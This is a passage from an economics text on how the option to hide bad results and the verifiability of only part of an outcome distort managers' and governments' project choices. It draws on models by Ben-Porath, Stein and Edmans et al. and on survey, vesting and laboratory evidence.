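In another version of the example, a foreign plan replaces the mixed plan and succeeds with probability 0.3 on the economy and 0.7 in foreign affairs. The harder task is foreign affairs under the economic plan and the economy under the foreign plan.

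Whichever plan voters expect, economic or foreign, they are harsher about silence on the other area, so the government prefers the other plan. It must therefore choose at random, with odds that make voters equally harsh about silence on either area. It chooses the economic plan one third of the time, which makes the overall probability of success 0.5 for each task and voters' belief after silence 1/3 for each.

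The agent randomizes in this way whenever the two projects have the same expected number of successes and a different task is harder under each project (Theorem 8). If one task is harder under one project, but the two tasks are equally hard under the other, the agent doesn't randomize. It takes the project with the better chance of success on the task that is harder under the first.

The agent's preference for the harder task resembles the taste for risk described earlier, and in the first pair of plans the two coincide. But they are different, as the distribution of the total outcome shows:

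| Plan | Both tasks fail | One succeeds | Both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| Mixed (0.7 and 0.3) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Foreign (0.3 and 0.7) | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

The mixed and foreign plans are equally risky, and both are strongly riskier than the economic plan. If a government can prove only the total number of successes, it never chooses the economic plan over either of them. If it can prove each result separately, it still never chooses the economic plan over the mixed one, but it chooses the economic plan over the foreign one a third of the time.

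In Theorem 9, Ben-Porath and colleagues give the general condition for one of these projects to be strongly riskier than another with the same mean, which is that both of the riskier project's success rates lie strictly between the other's. (The published statement has the two tasks the wrong way round, but the proof and the discussion after it give this condition.) Their earlier result that an agent never chooses the less risky project fails once the agent can disclose part of the outcome, because the agent sometimes chooses that project when neither task is always harder.

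Randomizing can also be wasteful. If the foreign plan's chance of success in foreign affairs falls from 0.7 to 0.65, the plan produces only 0.95 successes on average, but a government with α = 0 and q1 = 1/2 still chooses it about 64% of the time.

### What it means to be easy to verify favorably

Describing these biases as a preference for results that are easy to verify favorably is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent prefers projects that are likely to yield proof, likely to yield *good* proof, or likely to succeed where silence would be most damaging, and these can be different projects.

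A high chance of proof attracts the agent only if the proof is likely enough to show success. Suppose α is 0 and all successes are worth the same. A project that yields proof 90% of the time but succeeds only 20% of the time gives the agent a success it can prove 18% of the time. The agent prefers a project that yields proof 40% of the time and succeeds 60% of the time, because it gives the agent a success it can prove 24% of the time. If the first project's success rate rose to 30%, it would give the agent a success it can prove 27% of the time, and the agent would switch to it even though it would be half as likely to succeed as the other.

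When the observer judges silence on each task separately, the chance of good proof does not by itself predict the choice. The economic and mixed plans each produce half a provable success on average. The government chooses the mixed plan because more of its successes are in foreign affairs, where they change voters' minds the most. It therefore shifts towards the task on which it is less likely to have good news to show.

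If tasks also differ in how often they yield proof, the two effects can work against each other. For a task with access q and an expected success rate s, a small increase in the chance of success raises the observer's average belief in proportion to

q(1 − s) / (1 − q · s)

This rises with q and falls with s, so the agent favors tasks that are easy to prove and tasks that are hard to achieve. In the example, if the government has proof about the economy half the time, it still favors foreign affairs as long as it has proof there more than 30% of the time. Below that level, always choosing the mixed plan is no longer an equilibrium, because the scarcity of proof outweighs the harsher judgment of silence. If the government could never prove a success in foreign affairs, a better chance of one would not affect voters' beliefs, and its only reason to try would be its concern for the true outcome.

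## Distortion when only part of a result can be verified

The distortions described so far mostly depend on the agent's freedom to hide failures. But an agent who hides nothing can still choose badly if observers can verify only part of the outcome. For example, if a government can never prove a success in foreign affairs, a law that makes it publish all its evidence gives it no additional reason to pursue one.

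Economists call information *hard* if other people can verify it and *soft* if they cannot. A firm's quarterly earnings are hard, while the skill of its staff is mostly soft. Training staff lowers earnings now and may raise them years later. A manager who wants a high share price this year may therefore cut the training budget, even if the firm publishes every figure it has.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

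Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modeled a firm that publishes its earnings every year. Its "natural" earnings have a lasting part, which drifts from year to year, and a one-off part. Investors see only the total, so they treat high earnings this year as a sign of high future earnings.

The manager can secretly raise this year's earnings by an amount b, which lowers next year's by c(b). Published earnings are therefore

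natural earnings + b − c(last year's b)

For example, the manager could raise current earnings by spending less on looking after clients, or by charging high prices now and losing market share later. Investors would notice if the firm canceled a new factory, but they cannot easily tell the effect of these choices from an improvement in the business. If shareholders require a return of r, the first dollar of earnings brought forward costs the firm 1 + r dollars next year, which is a fair exchange. Each further dollar costs more, because the manager has to give up better investments to get it. The firm is therefore worth most when b, the amount brought forward, is zero.

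The manager sells a fraction 1 − α of a shareholding soon after the firm publishes its earnings, and keeps the rest. The payoff is

this year's earnings + (1 − α) · share price + α · next year's earnings / (1 + r)

Later earnings don't matter for the decision, because this year's b does not affect them.

Let w be the amount by which investors raise their forecast for every future year when this year's earnings are one dollar higher. It lies between 0 and 1, and it is larger when changes in earnings tend to last. A dollar a year forever is worth 1/r dollars today, so an extra dollar of earnings now raises the share price by w/r. The manager keeps borrowing until the next dollar would cost

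(1 + r) · [1 + (1 − α)w/r] / α

Suppose r is 10%, w is 1/2 and the manager sells 5% of the shares (α = 0.95). An extra dollar of earnings then adds 50 cents to the forecast for every future year and $5 to the share price. The manager gains the dollar plus 5% of the $5, or $1.25 in total, and will give up as much as $1.45 of next year's earnings to get it. The manager therefore rejects any hidden investment that returns less than 45%, while shareholders want every one that returns more than 10%. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* cites survey evidence that firms demand returns above their cost of capital, although they may have other reasons for doing so.

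If the marginal cost in this model rises steadily from $1.10 to $1.45 and the manager borrows $10 each year, the yearly repayment is about $12.70. The firm therefore publishes earnings $2.70 below their natural level every year. Investors understand this and add the $2.70 back when they value the firm.

The manager would still lose by stopping. In the first year without borrowing, earnings would be $10 lower than investors expected. Investors would take this as a sign of a weaker business, and the share price would fall by $50. The manager would lose $10 plus 5% of $50, or $12.50. The following year's earnings would be $12.70 higher, but that is worth only about $11 to the manager after discounting and the sale of shares.

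In the choice between a certain 4 and a gamble on 0 or 6, observers who suspected a gamble inferred a lower result when nothing was disclosed, which eventually made the gamble less attractive. Suspicion does not restrain Stein's manager in this way. Investors who expect more borrowing lower their estimate of natural earnings by a fixed amount, but an extra dollar of earnings still raises the share price by as much.

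Stein uses the model to answer two arguments that the stock market does not make managers short-sighted. The first is that share prices tend to rise when firms announce new investments. But if managers approve only projects that return at least 45%, an announcement is especially good news, so the price should rise even if managers invest too little. The second is that investors pay high prices for start-ups that lose money. But a start-up's current earnings are a poor guide to its future, so w is small and its manager has little reason to inflate them. The manager of a mature firm may face much more pressure to do so.

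### When publishing more leads to less investment

The firm in Stein's model always publishes its earnings. But in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016) let the amount of hard information vary. The following example uses their formulas with illustrative numbers.

1. The manager commits to a disclosure policy and sells part of the firm to an outside investor. Under this policy, the firm's report reveals its earnings with probability σ and otherwise contains no information.
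2. The firm turns out to be weak or strong, with equal odds. A weak firm is worth 100. A strong firm is worth 160 + 20λ, where λ is the share of the available investment that its manager makes. Investors see neither the firm's type nor λ.
3. A weak firm always has low earnings. A strong firm has low earnings with probability λ², because spending on things like training looks the same in the accounts as a loss.
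4. The shares trade at a price P equal to the firm's expected value given the report and the pattern of trading. A speculator who knows the true value also trades, and this reveals a strong firm half the time even if the report does not.
5. The true value V comes to light.

The manager's payoff is proportional to αV + (1 − α)P. (Edmans and colleagues put the weight ω on the price, so α here is their 1 − ω.)

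Suppose that α is 1/2, the report always reveals earnings (σ = 1), and investors expect a strong firm to invest fully. They then expect low earnings from every firm. After low earnings, a strong firm's price is 180 if trading reveals its type and 140 if it doesn't, so it averages 160. After high earnings, which only a strong firm can have, the price is 180.

A manager who secretly makes only half of the investment lowers the chance of low earnings from 1 to 1/4. The firm's true value falls from 180 to 170, but its expected price rises from 160 to 175. The manager gains more from the higher price than the shares lose in value, so full investment is not an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the manager makes only a third of the investment.

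| Probability that the report reveals earnings (σ) | Share of the investment made | Value of a strong firm | Average value of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 | 180 | 140 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 173.0 | 136.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.47 | 169.4 | 134.7 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 166.7 | 133.3 |

The manager invests fully only if σ is at most

2 · [α / (1 − α)] · (value added by full investment) / (difference in value between a strong firm that invests fully and a weak one)

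Here this is 2 · 1 · 20/80 = 0.5. The limit is higher if the manager cares more about true value or has better investments to make. It is lower if strong and weak firms differ more, because the manager then gains more from high earnings that identify the firm as strong.

If the firm could verify its true value, the manager would disclose it and invest fully, because the price would always equal the value. Publishing a figure does harm when it shows the cost of an investment but not its benefit. Edmans and colleagues conclude that prices with no information may be better than prices with partial information.

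Better earnings reports also reduce the outside investor's loss if a sudden need for cash forces a sale to someone who knows more about the firm. The investor therefore accepts a smaller stake for the same money. The manager weighs this benefit against the lost investment and chooses either full disclosure or the highest σ that still allows full investment. In the example, the manager picks σ = 0.5 unless the investor might have to sell more than 80% of the firm's shares. Firms with middling investment opportunities disclose the least, because weak opportunities are not worth protecting and managers will pursue very strong ones even under full disclosure.

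However, the manager may be unable to keep a promise to disclose less. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2013), in *The Real Costs of Disclosure*, an earlier version of the work, consider a manager who always has the earnings figure and decides afterwards whether to show it. Unraveling then forces the manager to disclose the figure, regardless of the announced policy. Unraveling led the agent to choose the best project in the model discussed earlier, but here it reduces investment to its level at σ = 1, so a legal limit on disclosure could make the firm more valuable.

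### A test that separates the two distortions

The distortion from hiding failures and the distortion from partial evidence respond differently to a law that makes the agent publish everything it can verify. Suppose an outcome is the sum of a hard part and a soft part, and an agent can choose between two projects (the numbers come from neither model):

- The patient project yields 2 in hard results and 6 in soft ones on average, for a total of 8.
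- The quick project yields 5 in hard results on average and nothing soft.

Luck affects the verifiable part of the result so much that the observer cannot tell from it which project the agent chose, but luck does not affect the unverifiable part.

The agent obtains evidence with probability q, and the law makes it publish that evidence. If the evidence reveals the whole outcome, the agent's expected payoff is

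[α + (1 − α)q] · (hard part + soft part)

plus terms that it cannot affect. The agent gives both parts the same weight, so it chooses the patient project. This is the benchmark from the earlier sections, in which an agent with no control over disclosure picks the first best.

If the evidence reveals only the hard part, the payoff is

[α + (1 − α)q] · (hard part) + α · (soft part)

again plus terms that the agent cannot affect. The observer's estimate of the soft part depends on which project the observer expects, and the agent's hidden choice cannot change it. The soft part therefore matters only through the agent's concern for the true outcome. The table shows what happens when α is 1/4.

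| Probability of evidence (q) | Weight on the hard part | Weight on the soft part | Project chosen | Total outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Patient | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.25 | Patient | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.25 | Quick | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | Quick | 5 |

The agent switches to the quick project once q exceeds 1/3. When the law forces the disclosure of every hard result, the agent will give up to four units of soft value for one unit of hard value.

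If compulsory publication restores the best choice, the agent had been exploiting its freedom to hide failures. If the choice stays bad or gets worse, it is distorted because the evidence covers only part of the outcome. In Stein's model, a law requiring publication would change nothing, because the firm already publishes its earnings. In the model of Edmans and colleagues, a law that raised σ above 0.5 would reduce investment.

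Compulsory publication can worsen the distortion from partial evidence even if the agent has no more evidence than before. An agent that can hide poor results benefits from a slightly better verifiable result only if that result is good enough to disclose. When publication is compulsory, every improvement in the verifiable result counts, so the agent has more reason to sacrifice value that can't be verified.

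A real agent may be subject to both distortions. A disclosure law would then remove its reason to gamble on hard results but give it more reason to neglect soft ones, so its decisions could get better or worse overall. It helps to look at *how* choices change as well as whether they improve, because freedom to hide failures favors projects with a wide spread of provable results, while partial evidence favors projects with too little soft value.

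### What managers say they would do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) ran the survey of more than 400 executives that Delaney and Thijssen cited, and reported it in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*. In late 2003 they emailed a questionnaire to 3,174 members of an organization of financial executives and handed out paper copies at a conference in New York. They also interviewed 20 more executives in depth. Of those surveyed, 78% would give up some economic value for smoother earnings. As Edmans and colleagues report, 80% would cut spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

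Firms have to report their earnings, so these answers point to the distortion from partial evidence. The answers don't fit Stein's model exactly, because a manager who wants smooth earnings may hold earnings down in a good year, while Stein's manager always pushes them up.

Some executives in the survey also said that they release bad news early to build credibility and avoid lawsuits, but poorly performing firms were more likely to delay it. This suggests that some managers hold back bad news, though it does not show that they choose projects with the option of withholding in mind.

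Only 10.4% of those who received the questionnaire answered it, and Graham and colleagues acknowledge that what executives believe or say may differ from what they do. The executives mostly thought they were making the right choice, because missing a target could cause a sharp fall in the share price.

### When managers are about to sell shares

*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) examines how chief executives behave when they have more reason to care about the current share price. Firms often pay executives in shares and options that they cannot sell until a set date, when the equity "vests". Boards usually fix these dates several years ahead, so the amount that vests in a given quarter is unlikely to depend on the firm's investment opportunities at the time.

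When the amount of equity vesting in a quarter is one standard deviation higher, chief executives sell about $140,000 more equity that quarter, or 16% of average equity sales. Growth in research and net capital spending falls by an annualized 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets.

A cut in investment may be good for a firm that was investing too much. If executives were making the firm more efficient, one might expect other costs to fall too, but Edmans, Fang and Lewellen found no change in operating expenses or the cost of goods relative to sales. The link between vesting and investment cuts was also generally weaker in firms with more large shareholders, who have reason to look beyond current earnings. Boards might also have timed the vesting to coincide with poor investment opportunities, but the result held when the researchers counted only equity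 granted at least two years earlier. Even so, Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019) say in *The long term consequences of short term incentives* that it is difficult to show that such cuts erode long-term value.

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen describe a related study in which Ladika and Sautner (2016) examined a change in accounting rules that led some firms to bring vesting dates forward. Investment fell at those firms too.

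Both studies show what happens when α falls, which strengthens either distortion. The cuts in spending fit the distortion from partial evidence, because a cut raises earnings that the firm will publish anyway. Firms also seem to have disclosed selectively. In quarters when more equity vested, they were more likely to issue positive earnings guidance but no more likely to issue negative guidance, and chief executives tended to sell shares right after the positive guidance. But these results do not show whether executives chose projects that might give them good news to announce.

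### When firms have to report more often

Rules that require more frequent reports come closer to the test above because they make firms publish more hard information. Edmans and colleagues summarize two studies of such rules. Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2015) found that US firms' investment declined when they moved from annual to semi-annual reports, and from semi-annual to quarterly ones. Ernstberger, Link, Stich and Vogler (2015) found that under a European Union requirement for quarterly reports, firms cut investment, and their operating performance improved in the short term but worsened in the long term.

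A fall in investment could also mean that more reporting has made the firm better off. Managers who can hide failures may invest too much, as in the earlier example of a firm that funds an unprofitable pilot to have something to disclose, and more reporting could remove the reason to run such pilots. The worse long-term performance in Europe counts against this explanation and favors the distortion from partial evidence.

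Stein describes a firm whose behavior fits the same pattern. Analog Devices, a semiconductor manufacturer, set up a subsidiary in 1980 to invest in young technology companies. At first, Analog's income statement did not include these companies' losses. In 1985, a change in accounting standards required Analog to include them, and over the next three years the resulting expenses averaged 18% of its profits. The subsidiary invested $9.7 million in 1984, $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's own research spending kept growing. Under the new rule, the costs of the investments appeared in earnings long before any benefits could. Other causes are possible in a single case, and Stein calls for a broader study.

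### When managers cannot falsify earnings

Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, estimated a model of managers who can boost earnings by misreporting them or by cutting investment in intangibles such as research. They used data on US listed firms from 1999 to 2015, including cases in which firms later had to correct their accounts. Investment in intangibles was about 2.5% lower in periods when firms overstated their earnings, which suggests that managers use both methods together.

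The researchers then used the model to simulate rules so strict that nobody misreports. In the simulation, managers distort investment more instead, and earnings become less informative about a firm's long-run value even though the figures are accurate. Investors therefore require a higher return, which raises the cost of capital by 0.3 percentage points, and average firm value falls by 5.7%.

Managers distort investment by raising and lowering spending to offset temporary swings in profit, and average investment in intangibles goes up. Because new products also benefit people outside the firm, overall welfare rises by 0.1% even as firms lose value. The penalty for misreporting that maximizes welfare is still about 2.6 times the estimated one, and the penalty that maximizes firm value is also higher than the estimate, so the model doesn't imply that regulators should tolerate more misreporting.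 When Terry and colleagues removed managers' incentives to boost or smooth earnings in a separate simulation, firm value rose by 2.4%.

Their simulation comes closest of these studies to directly measuring what happens when verifiable figures must be truthful but cover only part of a firm's value. It supports the claim that partial evidence distorts decisions, within a model that assumes managers have both tools. It does not measure the effect of hiding failures, because its managers publish false figures, which an agent with verifiable evidence cannot do.

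*Non GAAP Reporting and Investment* estimates a model in which managers have more discretion over what they disclose. Many firms publish their own versions of earnings alongside the official figure, often leaving out certain costs. The study finds that managers' ability to distort these versions leads to inefficient investment and costs just under 1% of average firm value. This setting is closer to choosing what to show, but the estimate covers distortion of a figure in general rather than the option to stay silent about a bad result.

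### Why the effect of hiding failures is hard to measure

None of these studies isolates the effect of being able to hide bad outcomes. The main obstacle, Terry and colleagues explain, is that "we almost never observe the information that has been concealed". They studied misreporting partly because firms that correct their accounts reveal the true figures. A firm that keeps quiet about a failed project usually leaves no such record.

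To isolate the effect, a study would need managers' freedom to withhold results to change while their concern for the share price stayed the same. The results would have to reveal most of a project's value, because partial evidence could also distort the choice. Researchers would also need to know which projects managers rejected, and how risky and valuable those were, because the theory predicts a change in the kind of project firms choose, not necessarily in how much they invest.

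## What the results assume and how the distortion can be reduced

Project F pays 0 or 6 with equal odds, and project G pays a certain 4. The agent gambles on F because the observer cannot see the choice, the agent can withhold a bad result, and the agent gains from being thought successful. In the basic model, removing any one of these conditions restores the efficient (first-best) choice, though removing one is harder in practice. The results also assume that evidence is exact and that the observer is suitably skeptical when the agent discloses nothing.

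### Letting the observer see the project

If the observer sees which project the agent takes, the observer's belief after silence depends on that project. With α = 0 and q1 = 1/2, the observer who sees no disclosure expects 2 if the agent chose F and 4 if the agent chose G. The agent can still hide a 0, but the observer allows for this. Correct beliefs average out to the mean of the chosen project, so the agent expects the observer's belief to average 3 under F and 4 under G, and chooses G. The same reasoning applies to any α and any set of projects.

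The observer has to know the project's odds as well as its name. Investors may know which compound a drug company is testing but have little idea how likely it is to work.

Visibility creates another problem if agents know their own ability and observers do not, because observers can then infer something about the agent from the choice. Suppose half of all managers are able and half are weak, and each chooses between a bold project worth 12 on average and a cautious one worth 11. The bold project depends so much on luck that observers learn nothing about ability from its result. If the manager chooses the cautious project, observers learn the manager's ability half the time. Each manager also gains 8 times the probability that observers assign to the manager being able.

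If everyone takes the bold project, observers learn nothing and each manager gets 12 + 4 = 16. If everyone takes the cautious project, an able manager gets 11 + 6 = 17 and a weak one gets 11 + 2 = 13. Able managers therefore prefer that everyone be cautious. Weak managers prefer that everyone be bold, but if observers assume that anyone who takes the bold project is weak, a weak manager who switches to it gets only 12. So every manager is cautious, and the average payoff falls from 16 to 15. Able managers gain only as much reputation as weak ones lose, so reputation does not make up for the loss.

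Everyone taking the bold project is also an equilibrium, but only if observers treat caution as a sign of weakness. That would be an odd inference, since able managers have the most to gain from a project that reveals ability. Making choices visible could therefore lead managers to take too little risk instead of too much. The disclosure model avoids this problem because its observer cares only about the outcome, not the agent's ability.

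### Certifying inputs or outputs

When observers cannot check the agent's choice, a certifier might do it for them. Camboni and Carnehl (2025), in *Inputs or Outputs*, ask what the certifier should test. The Energy Star label depends on an appliance's measured energy use, which is an output. ISO 9001, a standard for quality management, covers inputs such as procedures, training and audits.

In the model, each firm privately knows its productivity, and its output is its productivity times its input. Buyers care only about output but see only the test result, and they pay a price equal to the output they expect. A firm can withhold evidence of its input or output but cannot fabricate it. The certifier wants to maximize total output.

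Suppose, for illustration, that half the firms have a productivity of 4 and the other half 5, and that an input of e costs e². A firm that is indifferent between passing and failing chooses to pass.

| To pass, a firm needs | Input at productivity 4 | Input at productivity 5 | Average output | Can all firms fail in equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of 16 | 4 | 3.2 | 16 | No |
| Input of 4 | 4 | 4 | 18 | No |
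| Input of 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | Yes |
| Output of 20.5, or output of 17 with input of 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.1 | 18.75 | No |

No test that measures only output does better than the one in the first row. That test lets the more productive firms "coast on their talent", as Camboni and Carnehl put it, so they put in the least input even though theirs is the most valuable.

Requiring an input of 4.5 prevents this and gives the highest average output, but only if buyers are optimistic. A certified firm might have produced as little as 18. If buyers assume it did and pay only 18, no firm will spend the 20.25 it costs to pass, so buyers never find out that they were too pessimistic.

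The combined test in the last row guarantees buyers an output of at least 17. Passing costs the more productive firms 16.81, so they invest. Once they do, a certificate is worth at least 18.75, which covers the other firms' cost of 18.06.

Camboni and Carnehl prove that a test of output alone is never the best choice. A certifier who can count on the most favorable equilibrium should test only inputs, while one who fears the least favorable equilibrium should use a pass-fail test with the same structure as the last row. In their model, output follows exactly from productivity and input, so no firm can gamble on a lucky result. Their finding concerns effort and shows that testing the outcome people care about may not be the best way to improve it.

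### Taking disclosure out of the agent's hands

As with the auditor described earlier, an agent with α above zero chooses the first best if good and bad results are equally likely to become public. Publishing nothing would have the same effect, but it would leave observers uninformed, which matters if they must act on their beliefs, as voters do.

An agent facing a skeptical observer gains from committing in advance to disclose its results. A drug company, for instance, could arrange for an independent laboratory to send trial results straight to investors.

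A law that requires agents to publish whatever they find is harder to enforce, because the distortion arises precisely when outsiders cannot tell whether a silent agent has evidence. Suppose inspectors sometimes discover a hidden result afterwards and fine the agent. If the observer expects G, an agent with α = 0 that secretly took F and obtained evidence would either show a 6 or hide a 0. Hiding the 0 is worth 4 minus the expected fine, so F yields

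½ · 6 + ½ · (4 − expected fine) = 5 − ½ · (expected fine)

G yields 4, so the agent prefers G once the expected fine exceeds 2. An agent who gets a 0 would still hide it unless the expected fine exceeded 4. An expected fine between 2 and 4 therefore stops the gamble without stopping concealment. But if inspectors discover only one hidden failure in ten, the fine itself has to exceed 20 to stop the gamble. That is five times what G yields, and the agent may be unable to pay it.

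Even perfect enforcement works only if the agent's payoff rises in proportion to the observer's belief. Ben-Porath and colleagues assume that it does, and note that other payoffs add tradeoffs. For example, an incumbent who wins re-election only if voters estimate the outcome at 5 or more would choose F even if a law required publishing every result, because F reaches 5 half the time and G never does. Publication can also do harm if it covers only the verifiable part of the outcome. In the model of Edmans and colleagues, better earnings reports reduced investment for this reason.

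### When a team decides what to publish

Full publication can also weaken people's incentives to help each other. *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (Onuchic and Ramos, 2023) studies teams whose joint results may reflect well on some members and badly on others, such as a new product that is a technical success but poorly marketed. All members see the result, and the team has a rule for deciding whether to publish it.

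If any member can publish the result alone, unraveling leads to every result being disclosed. When all members have to agree, observers cannot tell who blocked publication, so some bad results can stay hidden even though observers know that the team has evidence.

Suppose a team has two members, and its result is either good (1) or bad (0) for each of them, independently. A member's effort raises the colleague's chance of a good result from 1/4 to 1/2 but does not affect their own. If the team publishes everything, neither member has a selfish reason to work.

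Now suppose both have to agree to publish, so that only results that are good for both come out. Observers who expect both members to work will value each of them at 1/3 when the team publishes nothing. A member who works gets

¼ · 1 + ¾ · ⅓ = 0.50

A member who secretly shirks gets

⅛ · 1 + ⅞ · ⅓ ≈ 0.42

The shirker does worse because a colleague with a bad result will veto publication, even when the result is good for the shirker. So both members will work if effort lowers their payoff by less than the difference, 1/12.

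The comparison reverses if effort improves only the worker's own result. With the same probabilities, effort is then worth 1/4 when the team publishes everything and 1/12 when both members must agree. Onuchic and Ramos prove more generally that letting any member publish gives the strongest incentives when effort benefits only the person who makes it. When effort benefits only colleagues, requiring consensus gives stronger incentives than letting any one member publish alone.

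Full publication is also an equilibrium when both members have to agree to it, but only if observers would assume the worst about both when nothing is published. In a two-person team, no pattern of individual votes could justify that belief. Members of these teams choose how hard to work but not which project to take, so the model does not show that secrecy would improve the choice between F and G. It does suggest that a publication rule meant to stop a team from gambling could make its members less willing to help each other.

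### Paying for the final outcome

An agent that cares only about the true outcome (α = 1) chooses the first best. For a company, this means basing the manager's pay on realized profits instead of the share price before the results are known. A partial shift toward the true outcome can be enough, since an agent with α = 1/2 already chooses G over F. But if all projects are equally provable and there is no challenger, guaranteeing 95% of the first best for any set of projects and any level of access requires an α of 0.81, and guaranteeing 99% requires an α of 0.96.

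Ben-Porath and colleagues explain why companies may find it hard to pay this way. The final outcome may take years to appear, and the manager needs an income in the meantime. If the company pays early, limited liability may prevent it from recovering the money after a failure.

Correcting the manager's pay only upwards creates a new reason to gamble. Suppose the company pays the manager in proportion to the market's early belief and adds to the payment if the final outcome is higher, but cannot take anything back if it is lower. If the market expects G, the manager earns 4 by choosing G. By choosing F, the manager earns 6 after a success, even without early proof, and keeps 4 after a failure. F therefore pays 5 on average, so the manager prefers it even if evidence never turns up.

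A fixed salary would provide an income without this side effect. But shareholders may want to renegotiate the contract after the manager has chosen a project. Suppose the manager receives a salary plus 1% of the final outcome, and a tenth of the shares belong to people who will have to sell early. The market expects G and prices the firm at 4. If the manager secretly took F and can prove an outcome of 6, disclosure would earn the early sellers an extra 0.2 in total, so they would be willing to pay the manager a bonus to disclose it.

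A manager who foresees this may choose F because of the bonus. With q1 = 1/2, the manager has a one in four chance of being able to prove a success, so any bonus above 0.04, a fifth of the sellers' gain, makes F more attractive than G. The contract then has the same effect as one that rewards a high early share price from the start. To prevent this, shareholders would have to commit to never paying for early good news, even when paying would benefit them.

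Longer vesting periods make executives wait before selling their shares, but firms can change these periods too. The firms that Ladika and Sautner studied brought vesting dates forward.

Voters cannot sign a contract like this with a politician, so the main remedy in elections is to give the challenger equal access to evidence.

### Evidence that may be wrong

The model assumes that evidence proves the outcome exactly. In an example from Ben-Porath and colleagues, a safe project pays 2 for certain, and a gamble pays 0 or 3 with equal odds. If evidence is exact and the agent cares little enough about the true outcome, choosing the safe project is never an equilibrium. A slight chance of error in the evidence seems to remove this distortion.

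Suppose a test of the outcome is right 99% of the time and otherwise gives one of the two wrong readings. An observer who is sure that the agent took the safe project is also sure that the outcome is 2, so if the agent shows a reading of 3, the observer will conclude that the test was wrong. The agent cannot change the observer's belief, so it gains nothing from the gamble, and choosing the safe project is an equilibrium.

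This works only because the observer is completely certain of the outcome. Suppose the safe project instead pays 2 with probability 0.98, and 0 or 3 with probability 0.01 each. Suppose also that the gamble occasionally pays 2, so that both projects have the same possible outcomes. A reading of 3 could now be correct. About two thirds of such readings come from a true 3 and almost all the rest from a misread 2, so the observer's estimate rises to 2.66. If the test is right 99.9% of the time, it rises to 2.95. An agent that cares little about the true outcome will again prefer the gamble.

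Ben-Porath and colleagues argue that whenever all projects have the same possible outcomes, the equilibria with very accurate evidence are close to those with exact evidence.

The more surprising a success would be, the more accurate the evidence has to be. If the safe project yields 3 only one time in a million, a reading of 3 from the 99% test raises observers' estimate to just 2.0002. An agent who cares even slightly about the true outcome would then not gamble. Imperfect tests may therefore discourage long shots when observers are confident that the agent is playing safe, but those observers will also dismiss some real successes as errors.

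All the results still hold if luck affects the outcome after the evidence appears, provided that the final outcome equals an early figure plus later gains and losses that average zero. The early figure is then still the best estimate of the final outcome.

### Observers who trust silence too much

A skeptical observer lowers the estimate when the agent shows nothing. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do this in a laboratory game where a sender could reveal private information to a receiver or withhold it. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

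The senders seem to have understood this. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* attributes the receivers' mistake to not accounting for how senders select what to show.

*Does voluntary information disclosure lead to less cooperation than mandatory disclosure?* (Kirchsteiger, Lenaerts and Suchon, 2022) cites an example from outside the laboratory. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that film studios take advantage of moviegoers who don't realize that films not reviewed before release tend to be of low quality.

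Misplaced trust changes who loses from the distortion. Suppose the observer correctly expects the agent to choose F but ignores the possibility that a silent agent is hiding a 0. The silence belief is then 3, F's mean, at every level of access. The table compares this trusting observer with a skeptical one when α = 0.

| Access to evidence (q1) | Probability of F, skeptical observer | Agent's payoff, skeptical observer | Probability of F, trusting observer | Agent's payoff, trusting observer |
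|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.38 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 4.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 3.8 | 1 | 4.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4.50 |

Better access to evidence no longer discourages the gamble, because the trusting observer is never suspicious of silence. F is still worth 3 on average, so investors who buy at the observer's estimate overpay by 0.75 when q1 is 1/2 and by 1.35 when q1 is 0.9.

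When q1 exceeds 2/3, the agent does better than it could by openly choosing G, so it has no reason to give up control over disclosure voluntarily. This strengthens the case for compulsory publication.

A column on VoxEU recommends that policymakers help customers understand what silence means. In this example, such help would always stop investors from overpaying, but it would reduce gambling only if q1 is above 1/2. Below that level, the agent chooses F even when the observer is fully skeptical.

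### Experiments in which people choose what to do and what to show

Kirchsteiger and colleagues studied disclosure in a game where people's own behavior determines what there is to disclose. In Brussels and Lille, 386 participants played 30 rounds with changing partners. In each round, the first player could opt out, which gave both players 5, or enter and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperated, each got 10. If only the first player cooperated, the second got 20 and the first got 1. If neither cooperated, each got 3.

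In some versions, the first player could see how often the second had cooperated in the past. The second player either had to disclose this record or could choose whether to. In two of the versions, the record had a 10% chance of not reaching the first player.

| Disclosure of the record | Rounds in which both cooperated | Second players willing to return cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 35.8% |
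| Mandatory | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| Voluntary | 23.6% | 53.0% |
| Mandatory, 10% failure | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| Voluntary, 10% failure | 21.3% | 47.3% |

Voluntary disclosure worked about as well as mandatory disclosure. Second players with better records were more likely to show them, and even in the early rounds first players were wary of those who showed nothing. When disclosure was voluntary, first players cooperated 46% of the time if they saw a record and 19% if they did not. When only chance could hide a record, the difference was much smaller, 37% against 27%.

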